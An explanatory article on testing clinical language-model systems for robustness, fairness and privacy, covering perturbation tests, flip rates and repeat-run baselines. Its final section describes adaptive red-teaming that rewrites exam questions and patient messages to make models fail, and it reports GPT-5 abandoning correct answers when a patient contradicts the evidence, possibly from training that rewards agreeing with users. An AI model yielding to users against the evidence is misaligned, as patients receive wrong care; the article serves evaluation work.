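# Testing clinical language models for robustness, fairness and patient privacy before use

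## What is being tested, and what would a failure look like?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to text. Hospitals and software companies now use these models in patient care to draft visit notes, summarise long records, suggest diagnoses, sort arriving patients by urgency and answer patients' questions. Before a model is used with real patients, someone has to find out how it goes wrong. Accuracy, or how often the answers are right, is the obvious thing to measure, but robustness, fairness and privacy need their own tests. Robustness is whether the answer holds when the input varies in ways that should not matter. Fairness is whether the system serves different groups of patients equally well. Privacy is whether patient information stays with the people entitled to see it.

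### The system around the model

The tests evaluate a *clinical language-model system*, meaning a language model together with the prompts, record access, tools and staff procedures through which people use it in care. The prompts include standing instructions from the vendor or hospital, such as to propose one urgency level and give a reason. Record access is the software that selects which parts of a patient's file the model receives. Tools are other programs the model can call, such as a dose calculator. Staff procedures determine who sees the output, when they see it, and whether anyone checks it before it affects a patient. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) also describes the model as often one part of a broader architecture.

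A change to any of these parts can change the result while the model stays the same. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own on HealthBench Professional, a test built from health conversations, and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, the company's product for doctors. The figures come from an OpenAI chart in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Claude Opus 4.7 (47.0) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (43.8) scored within five points of GPT-5.4 on its own, so here the surrounding product made more difference than the choice among those models. The Decoder questions how much of the gain comes from the clinical set-up and how much from the way the benchmark is built, so the true size of the effect is uncertain, but the bare model's score is still a poor guide to how the product performs.

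Hospitals mostly buy a model and build the rest of the system around it. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that among US hospitals using generative AI (AI that produces new content, including language models), 85% have tools from outside developers, 61% have tools from their electronic records supplier, and 29% report developing some themselves. They suspect that "self-developed" mostly means adapting a commercial model, such as by rewriting its prompts. Two hospitals with the same model can therefore run quite different systems, and test results from one may not hold at the other. The model can also change after the test, because providers update hosted models without notice. For this reason, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, recorded the exact model identifier and time of every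 request in their experiments.

### Where these systems are in use

Richwine and colleagues analysed survey answers from 2,203 US hospitals, collected between April and October 2025. Some 77% reported using generative AI. The uses closest to patient care were these:

| Use | What the system does | Share of hospitals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Note-writing | Turns a recording of a visit into a clinical note | 73% |
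| Decision support | Suggests or checks clinical decisions | 54% (includes older predictive software) |
| Messages to patients | Writes messages for the patient portal | 42% |
| Discharge summaries | Writes a summary for the patient going home | 34% |
| Nursing handoff | Summarises the chart for the next shift | 33% |
| Advice to patients | Runs a chatbot that patients use directly | 32% |

The survey did not list emergency triage as a separate category. It also counted a hospital as a user whether one clinic or all of them had the tool, so the percentages are a poor measure of how many patients the tools reach.

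Adoption of generative AI in US hospitals has grown fast, though less than a comparison of 31.5% in 2024 with 77% in 2025 suggests. The 2024 figure, from *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), covers only tools built into the electronic record, and the matching figure for 2025 is 61%. Some of these tools are already heavily used. ChatEHR, which writes plain-language summaries of patient records, logged 23,000 sessions from 1,075 trained users within three months of its broad rollout, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

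Doctors and patients also use these models without waiting for a hospital to install one. In a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), 81% of physicians reported using AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023, according to AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*. TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* gives 72% for the 2026 survey, so the evidence supports "most physicians" but not an exact share. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising medical research and standards of care. O'Reilly's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (2026) reports that 28% used AI for chart summaries and 17% for help with diagnosis. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% of US adults turn to AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. OpenAI reports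 in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that more than 230 million people a week bring health and wellness questions to ChatGPT. In most of those conversations, no clinician checks the answer before the person acts on it.

### An assistant for emergency triage

Triage means sorting patients by urgency when they arrive at an emergency department. Many departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5 (least urgent). *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* explains that the index takes into account both how sick the patient is and how many tests and treatments the visit will probably need.

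A nurse types a short arrival note into a hypothetical triage assistant, which fetches the patient's earlier records, proposes one of the five levels and adds a two-line summary of relevant history. The nurse accepts the level or changes it. One evening the note describes a 58-year-old man with pressure in the chest for an hour, sweating, nausea and a heart rate of 104. Suppose experienced triage nurses would all put him at level 2, which means he should see a doctor very soon.

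If the assistant proposes level 3, that is *under-triage*, a lower urgency than the condition warrants, and he may sit in the waiting room with a heart attack. Over-triage also harms patients, because it takes staff and beds away from sicker people. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* notes that most visits fall in the middle levels, where a small change in level can mean a large change in waiting time. Human triage is an imperfect standard for comparison, since even trained nurses may misclassify a substantial minority of patients. The same paper found that agreement between language models and human raters varied widely across earlier studies, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.125 to 0.899, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

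### Why the same note can get two answers

A language model handles text in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It writes by predicting one token, adding it to the text so far, and predicting the next. At each step the model computes a score for every token it could write. A setting called *temperature* controls how those scores become probabilities. With $y_i$ as the score of token $i$ and $T$ as the temperature, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) gives the probability as

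$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

Suppose the triage assistant is about to write the level and only two tokens are possible, "2" with a score of 2.0 and "3" with a score of 1.0. At temperature 1, the formula gives "2" a probability of 73% and "3" a probability of 27%. The program then draws a token at random with those odds, so about one run in four on the same note ends in level 3. The chance of level 3 falls to 12% at temperature 0.5 and rises to 38% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the program takes the highest-scoring token every time, so in theory identical input gives identical output.

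In practice, a model set to temperature zero often gives different outputs to the same prompt. Computers round the numbers in their calculations, and the rounding can differ slightly between runs depending on how the hardware schedules the work. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token then follows from a different text. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes this ripple effect. It matters more for current models, which usually write out a chain of reasoning before the answer and so have more places to diverge. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the small OpenAI model gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs to identical prompts roughly a quarter of the time at temperature zero, and Llama 3.1 8B did so less than a tenth of the time. Some models do not let users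 set the temperature at all, and *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 is one of them.

Two replies can both assign level 2 and explain it in different words, so the useful measure for triage is how often the level itself changes. The nearest medical evidence comes from *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026). The study ran 13 "decision models", which pick from a list of options instead of writing free text, three times each on 1,273 exam questions. Four of the models chose the same option in all three runs on every question they answered. The least stable did so on 92.3%. A model called JEV scored 88.30%, 87.98% and 88.14%, but its answer changed between runs on 24 questions. Average accuracy can therefore stay steady while individual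 answers change, which matters because a patient gets only one answer.

The *repeat-run floor* is the share of cases in which the answer changes when the identical input is run again. A tester needs that number before attributing a changed answer to a changed input. McKinney and colleagues recommend running each case repeatedly, with fixed settings and a locked version of the model.

### Three failures

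**Robustness.** The nurse is in a hurry and types "chest presure". The patient's condition is the same, but the assistant now proposes level 3. If this happens more often than the repeat-run floor can explain, the system lacks robustness to typing errors. Testers call such a controlled change to the input a *perturbation*, and it normally must not change the correct answer. Mistyping a heart rate of 104 as 140 could break that rule, since a careful nurse reading the note might change the level too. Some researchers define robustness more broadly: *A Comprehensive Survey on the Trustworthiness of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Aljohani, Hou and colleagues, 2025) includes accuracy, freedom from bias and resistance to deliberate attack. The narrower meaning is easier to test because it does not combine separate faults in one score.

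**Fairness.** A 58-year-old woman arrives, and her note matches the man's word for word except for her sex. The system assigns him level 2 and her the less urgent level 3. The two notes form a *counterfactual pair*, two versions of one case that differ only in a patient attribute. One such difference could be chance, but if the system rates women as less urgent across hundreds of pairs, it is making them wait longer for the same condition. Some differences between the sexes are warranted. Lower abdominal pain raises the possibility of pregnancy complications in a young woman but not in a young man, so the right level may differ. Telling warranted differences from unwarranted ones requires a more formal definition of fairness, of which there are several.

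**Privacy.** The assistant correctly proposes level 2 for the man, but its summary wrongly says he has HIV. The record software has matched his name to another patient's file. The nurse now knows that patient's diagnosis, and the man may too if he is reading the screen beside her. Private details can also leak if text from the previous case is still in the session, or if the model has retained details from patient records in its training data. Aljohani and colleagues therefore treat privacy as a risk in both training and use. These causes need different fixes, since a better model would not stop the record software from retrieving the wrong file.

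These failures may not show up in an accuracy score. Suppose the assistant assesses 500 men and 500 women and gets the level right for 900 of them. Its score is 90% whether it is right for 450 men and 450 women or for 475 men and 425 women. The privacy failure does not lower the score either, because the level was correct. Accuracy can also mislead when the dangerous cases are rare. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a condition that appears in 5% of notes, in which a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate and misses every case.

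A system can also pass tests of all three properties and be useless. An assistant that proposed level 3 for everybody would be unaffected by typing errors, give the same answer to both cases in each counterfactual pair and reveal nobody's diagnosis. The tests are informative only for a system that is accurate enough to be worth using.

### MedQA and HealthBench

Two *benchmarks*, fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, come up often in this field. The exam-style one, MedQA, has an English test set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Most give a short patient case followed by four options. The human pass mark is 60%. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested 14 models in September 2026, and all passed, scoring from 67.5% to 94.7%. In October, Freyer and colleagues recorded 96.86% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The best models have little room left to improve,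 though scores fall when testers withhold the answer options, and a high score is weaker evidence of clinical ability than it looks.

HealthBench is an open-ended test in which the model has to write a reply to each of 5,000 health conversations. Physicians from 60 countries, 262 in all, helped to write its rubrics, which list what a good reply should contain or avoid (*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, 2025). The rubrics reward things that a multiple-choice exam cannot test, such as asking for missing information or sending someone to urgent care. A language model applies the rubrics, since human marking at that scale would be slow and expensive. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), which compares 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks, places HealthBench among the hardest of its open-ended tests. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that the performance of 2025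 models dropped by a third in the worst case, and that the things they handled unreliably included emergencies and requests for missing context.

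## Does the answer stay the same when the wording or quality of the input changes?

*Perturbation testing* measures how much a system's answers change when the same case is worded differently or contains errors. One nurse may type "58M, chest pressure 1h, sweaty", while another describes the same patient in two full sentences with a spelling mistake in each. A patient using a chatbot may write that an elephant is sitting on his chest.

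### How the test works

1. The tester collects cases like the ones the system will meet, including borderline cases, where a small push can change the answer. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, wrote 50 vignettes (short written patient cases) that mix clear emergencies with borderline cases and atypical ones containing misleading cues.
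2. The tester makes one kind of change at a time, by hand, with a simple program or with another language model.
3. Clinicians confirm that the change left the medicine intact. Ideally they assign a triage level to the altered note without having seen the original. If the two versions get different levels from clinicians, the pair is no use as a test.
4. The system runs several times on each version, with the same settings and the same model version.
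5. The tester compares how often the answer differs between versions with how often it differs between runs of one version.

Robustness studies often don't involve clinicians, although a change to the input that looks harmless to a programmer can alter its clinical meaning. In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies of robustness in medical models and found that 19 reported expert involvement. The table shows seven common kinds of change, applied to the arrival note of the 58-year-old man with chest pressure.

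| Change | Example | When the correct level might really change |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "One hour of pressure in the chest, with sweating and nausea" | The rewrite adds or drops a finding |
| Typing errors | "chest presure" | The error falls in a number or a drug name |
| Reordering | Heart rate first, chest pressure last | The order told the reader which symptom came first |
| Missing data | "Heart rate not recorded" | The missing fact would have decided the level |
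| Irrelevant detail | "His neighbour has shingles" | The detail matters after all, such as a long flight before leg pain |
| Tone | "Oh god, this awful pressure!" | The strong words are a symptom, as in "the worst headache of my life" |
| Lay language | "Like an elephant sitting on my chest" | The patient leaves out something a nurse would have recorded |

Missing data differs from the other changes because it takes away evidence. If the note omits the heart rate, a good system might reasonably ask for it or choose a more cautious level. A test with missing data therefore needs its own answer key, written for the incomplete note.

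### Flip rate and repeat-run floor

The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which the answer changes after a perturbation. A tester compares it with the repeat-run floor. For $n$ notes, let $a_i$ be the system's answer to note $i$, $a'_i$ its answer when the same note runs a second time, and $b_i$ its answer to the altered note. Then

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[b_i \neq a_i], \qquad \text{repeat-run floor} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[a'_i \neq a_i]$$

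where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

Suppose a tester runs the triage assistant twice on the same 1,000 notes, and 40 get a different triage level the second time, so the floor is 4%. After the tester paraphrases the notes, 90 get a different level, so the flip rate is 9%. The wording therefore accounts for about 5 percentage points, but without the re-run the tester would have attributed all 9 to it.

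Subtracting the floor from the flip rate is only a rough correction. If the assistant gives a borderline note level 3 in half of its runs and level 2 in the other half, two runs on the identical note will disagree half the time. If a paraphrase raises the chance of level 3 to 90%, the original and the paraphrase will still disagree half the time (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9). The subtraction then gives an effect of zero, even though the patient is now far more likely to get level 3. In general, if the chance of level 3 moves from $p$ to $q$, the expected gap between flip rate and floor is $(q-p)(1-2p)$, which approaches zero as $p$ approaches one half. Running each version ten times or more and comparing how often level 3 comes up avoids this problem. It also shows which notes the wording affected, which a single pair of runs cannot do.

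*Loss of accuracy* is the share of correct answers on the original notes minus the share on the altered ones. It can be small even when many answers flip. Suppose the assistant gets 900 of the 1,000 original notes right. Of the 90 flips after paraphrasing, 45 go from right to wrong, 40 go from wrong to right and 5 go from one wrong level to another. Accuracy falls only from 90% to 89.5%, even though 45 patients have lost a correct answer.

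Not all 45 patients are in danger. If a patient with a sprained ankle moves from level 5 to level 4, they are seen a little early. The worrying flips are those that move a sick patient to a less urgent level, and they need a separate baseline, measured by re-running the unchanged notes. If 18 patients drop from a correct level 2 to level 3 after paraphrasing, and 4 do so on a plain re-run, paraphrasing has added about 14 cases of under-triage per 1,000 notes. A hospital can act on that number more easily than on "9% flipped".

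### Repeat runs on real emergency patients

The 4% floor in the example may be too low. *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) tested the models on 16,107 consecutive adult walk-in visits to a German emergency department between October 2023 and February 2024. The models had to assign an Emergency Severity Index level from what nurses had recorded at triage, including the complaint, vital signs and some free text. Repeat runs varied substantially in 23% of cases. "Substantial variability" may cover more than a changed level, so 23% is not necessarily the share of answers that change on a repeat run. Still, if that share is close to a fifth, a perturbation study without re-runs would be nearly impossible to interpret.

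How the researchers prompted the model also mattered a great deal. Agreement with the nurses ranged from a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.18 to 0.75, and only a prompt that led the model through triage step by step came near the top of that range. Benning and colleagues think this kind of prompting had more influence than the model's design or size. A hospital that rewrites its standing prompt should therefore repeat its robustness tests, even if the model has not changed.

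### Patient messages with typing errors, odd spacing and strong feelings

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful study of wording so far. The researchers took 61 messages to cancer doctors, which GPT-4 had written together with short patient records, and 147 health questions posted on Reddit. They left out conditions tied to one sex, then altered every case in nine ways. A program inserted typing errors (3% of characters), added stray spaces and line breaks, switched everything to capitals or lower case, and turned full stops into exclamation marks. A small language model, Llama-3-8B, rewrote the messages to sound unsure or "colorful", and swapped or removed the patient's gender.

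Four models replied to every version three times: GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and the medical model Palmyra-Med. Llama-3-8B then reduced each reply to three yes-or-no answers: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they should get a resource such as a test. The researchers measured every shift against fresh runs of the original message, so the repeat-run floor is already out of the numbers. For the question about managing at home, the changes in wording and format had these effects:

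| Change to the message | Extra answers that changed (points) | Extra patients wrongly moved to home care (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

The result in the lower-case row is the hardest to justify, because capitalization carries no medical information, while colorful language might tell a doctor something about a patient's distress. The other two answers changed less. The answer on whether to see a clinician changed in an extra 1 to 5% of cases, depending on the perturbation.

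The models did worse for women than for men, making about 7% more errors for female patients after the program added stray spaces. Most of the perturbations changed recommendations about seeing a clinician more for women than for men, and more often removed a visit that a woman needed. Men's recommendations about managing at home were less stable in some conditions, but the models wrongly told more women to stay at home. The men and women in the data had different complaints, so part of the gap could come from the mix of cases. The pattern also appeared when the researchers removed the gender markers and grouped patients by the gender each model guessed, which suggests that style alone can signal a patient's gender.

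Gourabathina and colleagues also tried seven of the changes on 1,333 cases, mostly exam-style, with a simulated patient answering the model's questions. Diagnostic accuracy fell by an average of 7.5% when the model read the case as a single written vignette and 7.6% in a conversation of several turns, which does not support their conclusion that conversation makes the problem worse. Although the changes were very different, nearly every fall was between 5% and 9%, so something common to all the altered runs may account for part of the fall.

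The models date from 2023 and 2024. A language model wrote some of the alterations and read the replies, though the researchers checked its work by hand. Clinicians' reference answers covered only 80% of the cancer messages and 60% of the Reddit posts. The exact effect sizes should not be assumed to hold for current products, but the design should be reused because it includes a baseline, records the direction of each changed answer, and judges the changes against a clinical standard.

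### Missing words

In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion about typing errors. The study used a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older medical model that sorts text instead of writing it. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of tweets, sort medical abstracts by disease and answer questions about clinical notes. Joshi misspelled words, replaced them with similar-sounding words ("decease" for "disease") or removed them, each at three levels of severity.

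Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 results (56%), and fell by more than half in 15. Joshi scored each of 72 test conditions on three or four measures, so the 270 results provide less evidence than 270 separate tests would. Performance collapsed in four of the 72 conditions, each time after words were removed.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Gourabathina and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Joshi measured average performance, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out. Gourabathina and colleagues counted the individual answers that changed. They also found that overall accuracy on the patient messages held steady while harmful errors rose.

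Some of Joshi's improvements are also less impressive than they appear. One abstract described cancer of the gallbladder, which the reference key classified as digestive disease. The model classified it as a tumour, which was medically defensible but marked wrong. When the program garbled the words "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model switched to digestive disease and was marked correct.

Removing words is a harsher test because it can remove clinical meaning. In one of Joshi's examples, "scleral icterus" (yellowing of the whites of the eyes) loses its second word, and the question no longer makes sense. Leaving out a defined part of the history is a cleaner test. In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025), GPT-4o stayed fairly accurate when the case lacked some of the history, examination or test results, while Gemini 1.5 Flash depended more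 on the past medical history. However, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped when the prompt included someone else's wrong opinion, confidently worded. A referral letter containing the phrase "this is clearly reflux" could have the same effect in practice.

### Instructions to the model

The instructions from the hospital or doctor vary as well as the patient's text. In *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models*, Harada (2026) kept the clinical facts the same and compared a neutral prompt with 20 ordinary variants that were more polite, more urgent, briefer or written for a different reader. The study tested three models small enough to run on one workstation (DeepSeek-R1 14B, Gemma 3 12B and gpt-oss 20B) on six invented emergencies, each unfolding in three stages. At every stage, the model gave probabilities for ten diagnoses and eight actions,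 such as giving antibiotics or moving the patient to intensive care.

The actions changed more than the diagnoses for every model and every set of standing instructions. At the last stage, the top action differed from the one given under the neutral prompt in 25% to 58% of comparisons. For Gemma under the basic instructions, the share rose from 4% at the first stage to 39% at the last. Each stage continued the same conversation, so an early difference could contribute to later ones.

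Harada compared each variant directly with the neutral prompt without subtracting the switching that occurs when the same prompt is run again, so some of the switching is probably run-to-run noise. The study also had no answer key, and two different actions may both be reasonable for the same patient. Even so, the gap between diagnosis and action suggests that scoring only the diagnosis can miss problems, which matters for a triage assistant because its output is an action.

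An instruction to be consistent and stick to the evidence reduced Gemma's average divergence by 27% but did almost nothing for the other two models. Vendors sometimes offer prompt changes like this as a fix for instability.

### Contradiction and emotion in newer models

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested newer systems, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its audit, AI-MASLD, gives each model a clean version and a stressed version of 240 cases, divided into six sets of 40. The stresses are irrelevant noise, colloquial rewording, a patient who contradicts the findings, emotional language, a scrambled timeline and changed demographic details.

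The seven models performed similarly on clean cases. Five of them got 39 of 40 right on a clinical-priority task, and under stress testing the four largest models reversed only 5% of their correct answers on that task. This is reassuring for triage, which mostly involves judging priority.

The models differed when the patient's story conflicted with objective results, as when a man with blood tests typical of alcoholic liver damage insisted that he did not drink. In these cases GPT-5 abandoned nine of its correct answers (27%), compared with 15% for Qwen3-Max, 10% for Gemini 3 Pro and 6% for DeepSeek. In five of GPT-5's nine reversals, the other three models all kept the correct answer. Shen and colleagues suspect the cause is training on human ratings, which can reward agreeing with the user, but this is a guess from the pattern of errors. There were also so few cases that one changed answer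 moves a model's rate by about three percentage points, and DeepSeek's 6% represents only two changed answers.

This also stretches the meaning of "perturbation", because a patient's denial is new information that a doctor should give some weight. The test works only because the blood results in these cases are strong enough to outweigh the denial, and the tester has to make that clinical judgement correctly for every case.

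Emotional language had opposite effects on different models. Shen and colleagues scored replies on how much relevant information they contained and how concisely they presented it. When the input contained emotional language, the score fell by 39% for GPT-5 and rose by 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. A general conclusion about how models respond to upset patients would therefore be wrong for some models, so a hospital has to test the one it is buying.

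In the one comparison available, extra training on medical text made a model more likely to reverse correct answers when contradicted. The original 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reversed 27% of its correct answers, while the version with the extra training reversed 50% (14 of 28).

### Patients' own words

Lay language is perhaps the most important change to test, because many people now take their symptoms straight to a chatbot. *Clinical prompts reshape LLM accuracy in otolaryngology* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study from the journal *Otolaryngology* that covered 80 consecutive outpatients at two university hospitals and 40 published case reports. ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received each case in a physician's formal terms and in a patient's everyday language, and two ear, nose and throat specialists graded the replies. Replies to the patient-style prompts were less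 accurate on the history, the symptoms and the main diagnosis (p < 0.001 for each), though Yesil does not give the size of the drop. The main diagnosis was also right less often in complex cases (28.7%) than in moderately complex ones (54.6%).

Models may do worse on patients' wording because they understand doctors better than patients, or because the physician's version contains more medical information. A physician who turns "the room spins when I roll over in bed" into "positional vertigo" has already done part of the diagnosis. If the physician's version does contain more information, the drop measures the value of having a clinician ask the questions. Separating the two explanations would take a third version, in plain words but with every clinical fact in the physician's version. The distinction hardly matters to a hospital deciding whether to give patients a chatbot, because patients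 will not supply the physician's version.

### Do the changes resemble real input?

Chang and colleagues judged only 11 of their 33 studies to be clinically plausible, meaning that a clinician could have sent the model something similar in ordinary work. Three more were mixed. Of the 19 implausible studies, 15 were designed to mislead the model, for instance by asking it to explain why a wrong exam answer was correct. Three used material that no clinic produces, and one changed a basic attribute of the patient.

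Their rules for which changes to a note are plausible depend on small details. Recording the heart rate as "not documented" is plausible because nurses write that, but having a program replace it with an artificial masking symbol is not. Wrong information is plausible if it could come from a patient's faulty memory or a bad handover, and implausible if its only purpose is to trick the model. Deliberate trickery can help find a system's worst failures, but it doesn't measure how often the system will fail on a hospital's ordinary notes.

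By this standard, typing errors in 3% of characters seem realistic, but errors in up to half of the characters, the upper end of Joshi's range, do not. The rule on swapped attributes is harder to defend. Chang and colleagues give the instruction "Please swap the gender in the following text" as their example of an implausible input. Gourabathina and colleagues used those words, but they gave them to the model that prepared the notes. The models under test received an ordinary note about a man or a woman, which is plausible. Testers should judge plausibility by whether the text that reaches the tested system looks real, however they produced it.

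Most of the studies in the review also tested a single prompt, whereas a diagnosis develops over hours as results come in. Harada's staged cases come closer to this, but all six were invented. Real records, like those of Benning and colleagues, are realistic but make it hard to isolate the effect of one change, since no two real patients differ only in the spelling of their notes. The obvious compromise is to start from real notes and add the errors that local staff make, at the rate they make them.

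Even when the changes to the input are realistic, a model's responses need to be compared with clinicians'. Doctors also react to how a patient talks, and a model whose answers shift with tone might be reproducing that pattern. Without the comparison, the rate at which a model changes its answers cannot show whether it is less consistent than the clinicians it would assist. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares clinicians' and models' treatment decisions on cases altered in gender, style and format.

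### When a low flip rate misleads

A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Some elderly patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have no fever. Suppose the triage assistant counts "no fever" as a sign of lower risk and assigns all of these patients level 3. If it still assigns level 3 when their notes are paraphrased, misspelled or put in capitals, the flip rate for these patients is zero even though all of them are under-triaged.

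The way researchers define the flip rate can hide this further. Shen and colleagues count only flips away from a correct answer, as a share of the answers that were correct to begin with, so they leave out cases the model got wrong from the start. For the medically trained Qwen model, that excluded 12 of the 40 contradiction cases. This definition can also change how the models rank. DeepSeek's rate of 0.059 fits 2 flips among 34 correct answers, and Qwen3-Max's rate of 0.150 fits 6 flips among 40. On those counts, Qwen3-Max kept 34 correct answers under stress and DeepSeek kept 32, even though Qwen3-Max's flip rate was more than double DeepSeek's. These totals leave out any wrong answers that became right.

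Shen and colleagues also describe a Qwen model compressed to run on cheaper hardware. It had the lowest flip rate of all on the priority task, at 2.6%, but its replies under noise scored 1.06 for relevant information, against 4.98 for GPT-5. The model got 39 of 40 priority cases right on clean notes and only one of those wrong under stress, so it was making judgements, and most were correct. Shen and colleagues go too far when they call these judgements absent rather than stable and compare the model to advanced cirrhosis, where a liver enzyme test can look normal because too few liver cells are left to leak the enzyme. However, the low flip rate did hide how little the rest of its replies contained. An assistant that proposes a priority level and also summarises the history needs testing on both.

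Stability tests can also miss problems when they discard answers. Harada compared two replies only if both followed the required format. Under the instruction meant to improve stability, gpt-oss broke the format in 40% of its replies at the last stage, and its stability figures exclude those replies. A nurse using the model could still receive an unreadable answer, which is also a failure of stability.

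A tester can close most of these gaps by publishing the counts behind the rate: how many answers stayed right, stayed wrong, went from right to wrong, went from wrong to right, or could not be used. The tester should also split the "stayed wrong" count by condition and direction, because the patients with sepsis and no fever appear only in that count.

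## What happens when the tester tries to make the model fail?

Perturbation tests use changes that the tester picked beforehand. In *red-teaming*, the tester searches for inputs that make a system fail, and reads each reply before choosing the next input. Suppose the triage assistant correctly puts the man with chest pressure at level 2. A red-teamer might add that the referring doctor suspects reflux. If the level stays the same, the next version might also mention two recent patients with the same symptoms and healthy hearts. The search ends when the level changes or the tester gives up.

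Fixed tests have some advantages over adaptive ones. *CARES*, a benchmark of more than 18,000 harmful and harmless medical prompts, gives every model the same items, so scores are easy to compare. It also detects models that refuse safe but oddly worded questions. However, developers can tune a model to a published test. Adaptive tests are harder to prepare for because they generate new items on every run, but this also means that each model is tested on different items.

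### How DAS searches for a failure

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, gave the tester's job to other language models. They call the framework Dynamic, Automatic and Systematic (DAS) red-teaming, and it covers robustness, bias, privacy and invented facts. The robustness test on MedQA exam questions runs as follows:

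1. The model answers the original questions. The researchers sample 100 that it got right.
2. The instruction changes from "only one option can be correct" to "more than one option can be correct", and stays that way for the rest of the test.
3. A controlling model, OpenAI's o3, picks from six permitted changes and applies them to the original question. It may not invent others.
4. The tested model answers. If its answer differs from the key for the changed question, the search stops and records a failure.
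5. If the answer is right, the controlling model reviews the exchange and tries something else. The first three rounds favour one or two changes, and the last two use larger combinations.
6. A model that is still right after five rounds has survived that question.

An appendix to the preprint *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) rates how plausible each change is in real use.

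| Change | Effect on the question | Correct answer | Rated plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer negation | "None of the options are correct" replaces the right option | Changes | Low |
| Question inversion | "Best drug" becomes "not the best drug" | Changes | Low |
| Choice expansion | Four or five options become eight or nine | Stays | Low |
| Narrative distraction | An irrelevant remark appears, such as a relative's illness | Stays | Medium |
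| Cognitive bait | Three added sentences favour a wrong answer | Stays | High |
| Physiological impossibility | One number becomes impossible, such as a temperature of 48°C | Changes | High |

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models, in versions dated from August 2024 to June 2025. The median model failed on 94% of the questions it had first answered correctly. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, failing on 69%, while Gemma-3, Llama-4-Scout and HuatuoGPT-o1 failed on all of them. Some of the weakest models often failed in the first round, whereas o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 usually failed only after several changes had accumulated. The number of rounds before failure therefore distinguishes models with similar final failure rates.

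A second test used 192 open-ended HealthBench cases and the six models that scored best on them. An attacking model chose one criterion that the tested model's first reply had met, such as sending the patient to an emergency department, and rewrote the message once to try to make the tested model fail it. This worked in more than 70% of cases for every model, and in 76% on average.

### What the 94% measures

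The 94% comes from a worst-case search, so it cannot estimate how often a model fails in care. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of producing a failure, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in five is

$$1-(1-p)^5$$

If five attempts were independent, a model that fails on 20% of single attempts would fail at least once on 67% of questions. The attempts in DAS are not independent, since the controlling model learns from earlier rounds, so nobody can calculate the failure rate for a single attempt from the 94% figure. MCML's *Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), a summary from the Munich machine-learning centre where several of the researchers work, is subtitled "Why Medical AI Fails in the Real World", but none of the tests took place in real care.

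Three of the six changes alter the correct answer, so some of the "lost" answers are responses to a different question, and a model that repeated its first answer would be wrong. Question inversion was the most damaging single change, with an average failure rate of 60%. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that models match surface patterns instead of understanding the medicine. But inverted questions are also scored much more harshly, because the model has to name every remaining option and gets no credit for a partial list. A model that judged each of five options correctly 90% of the time would get all five right only 59% of the time.

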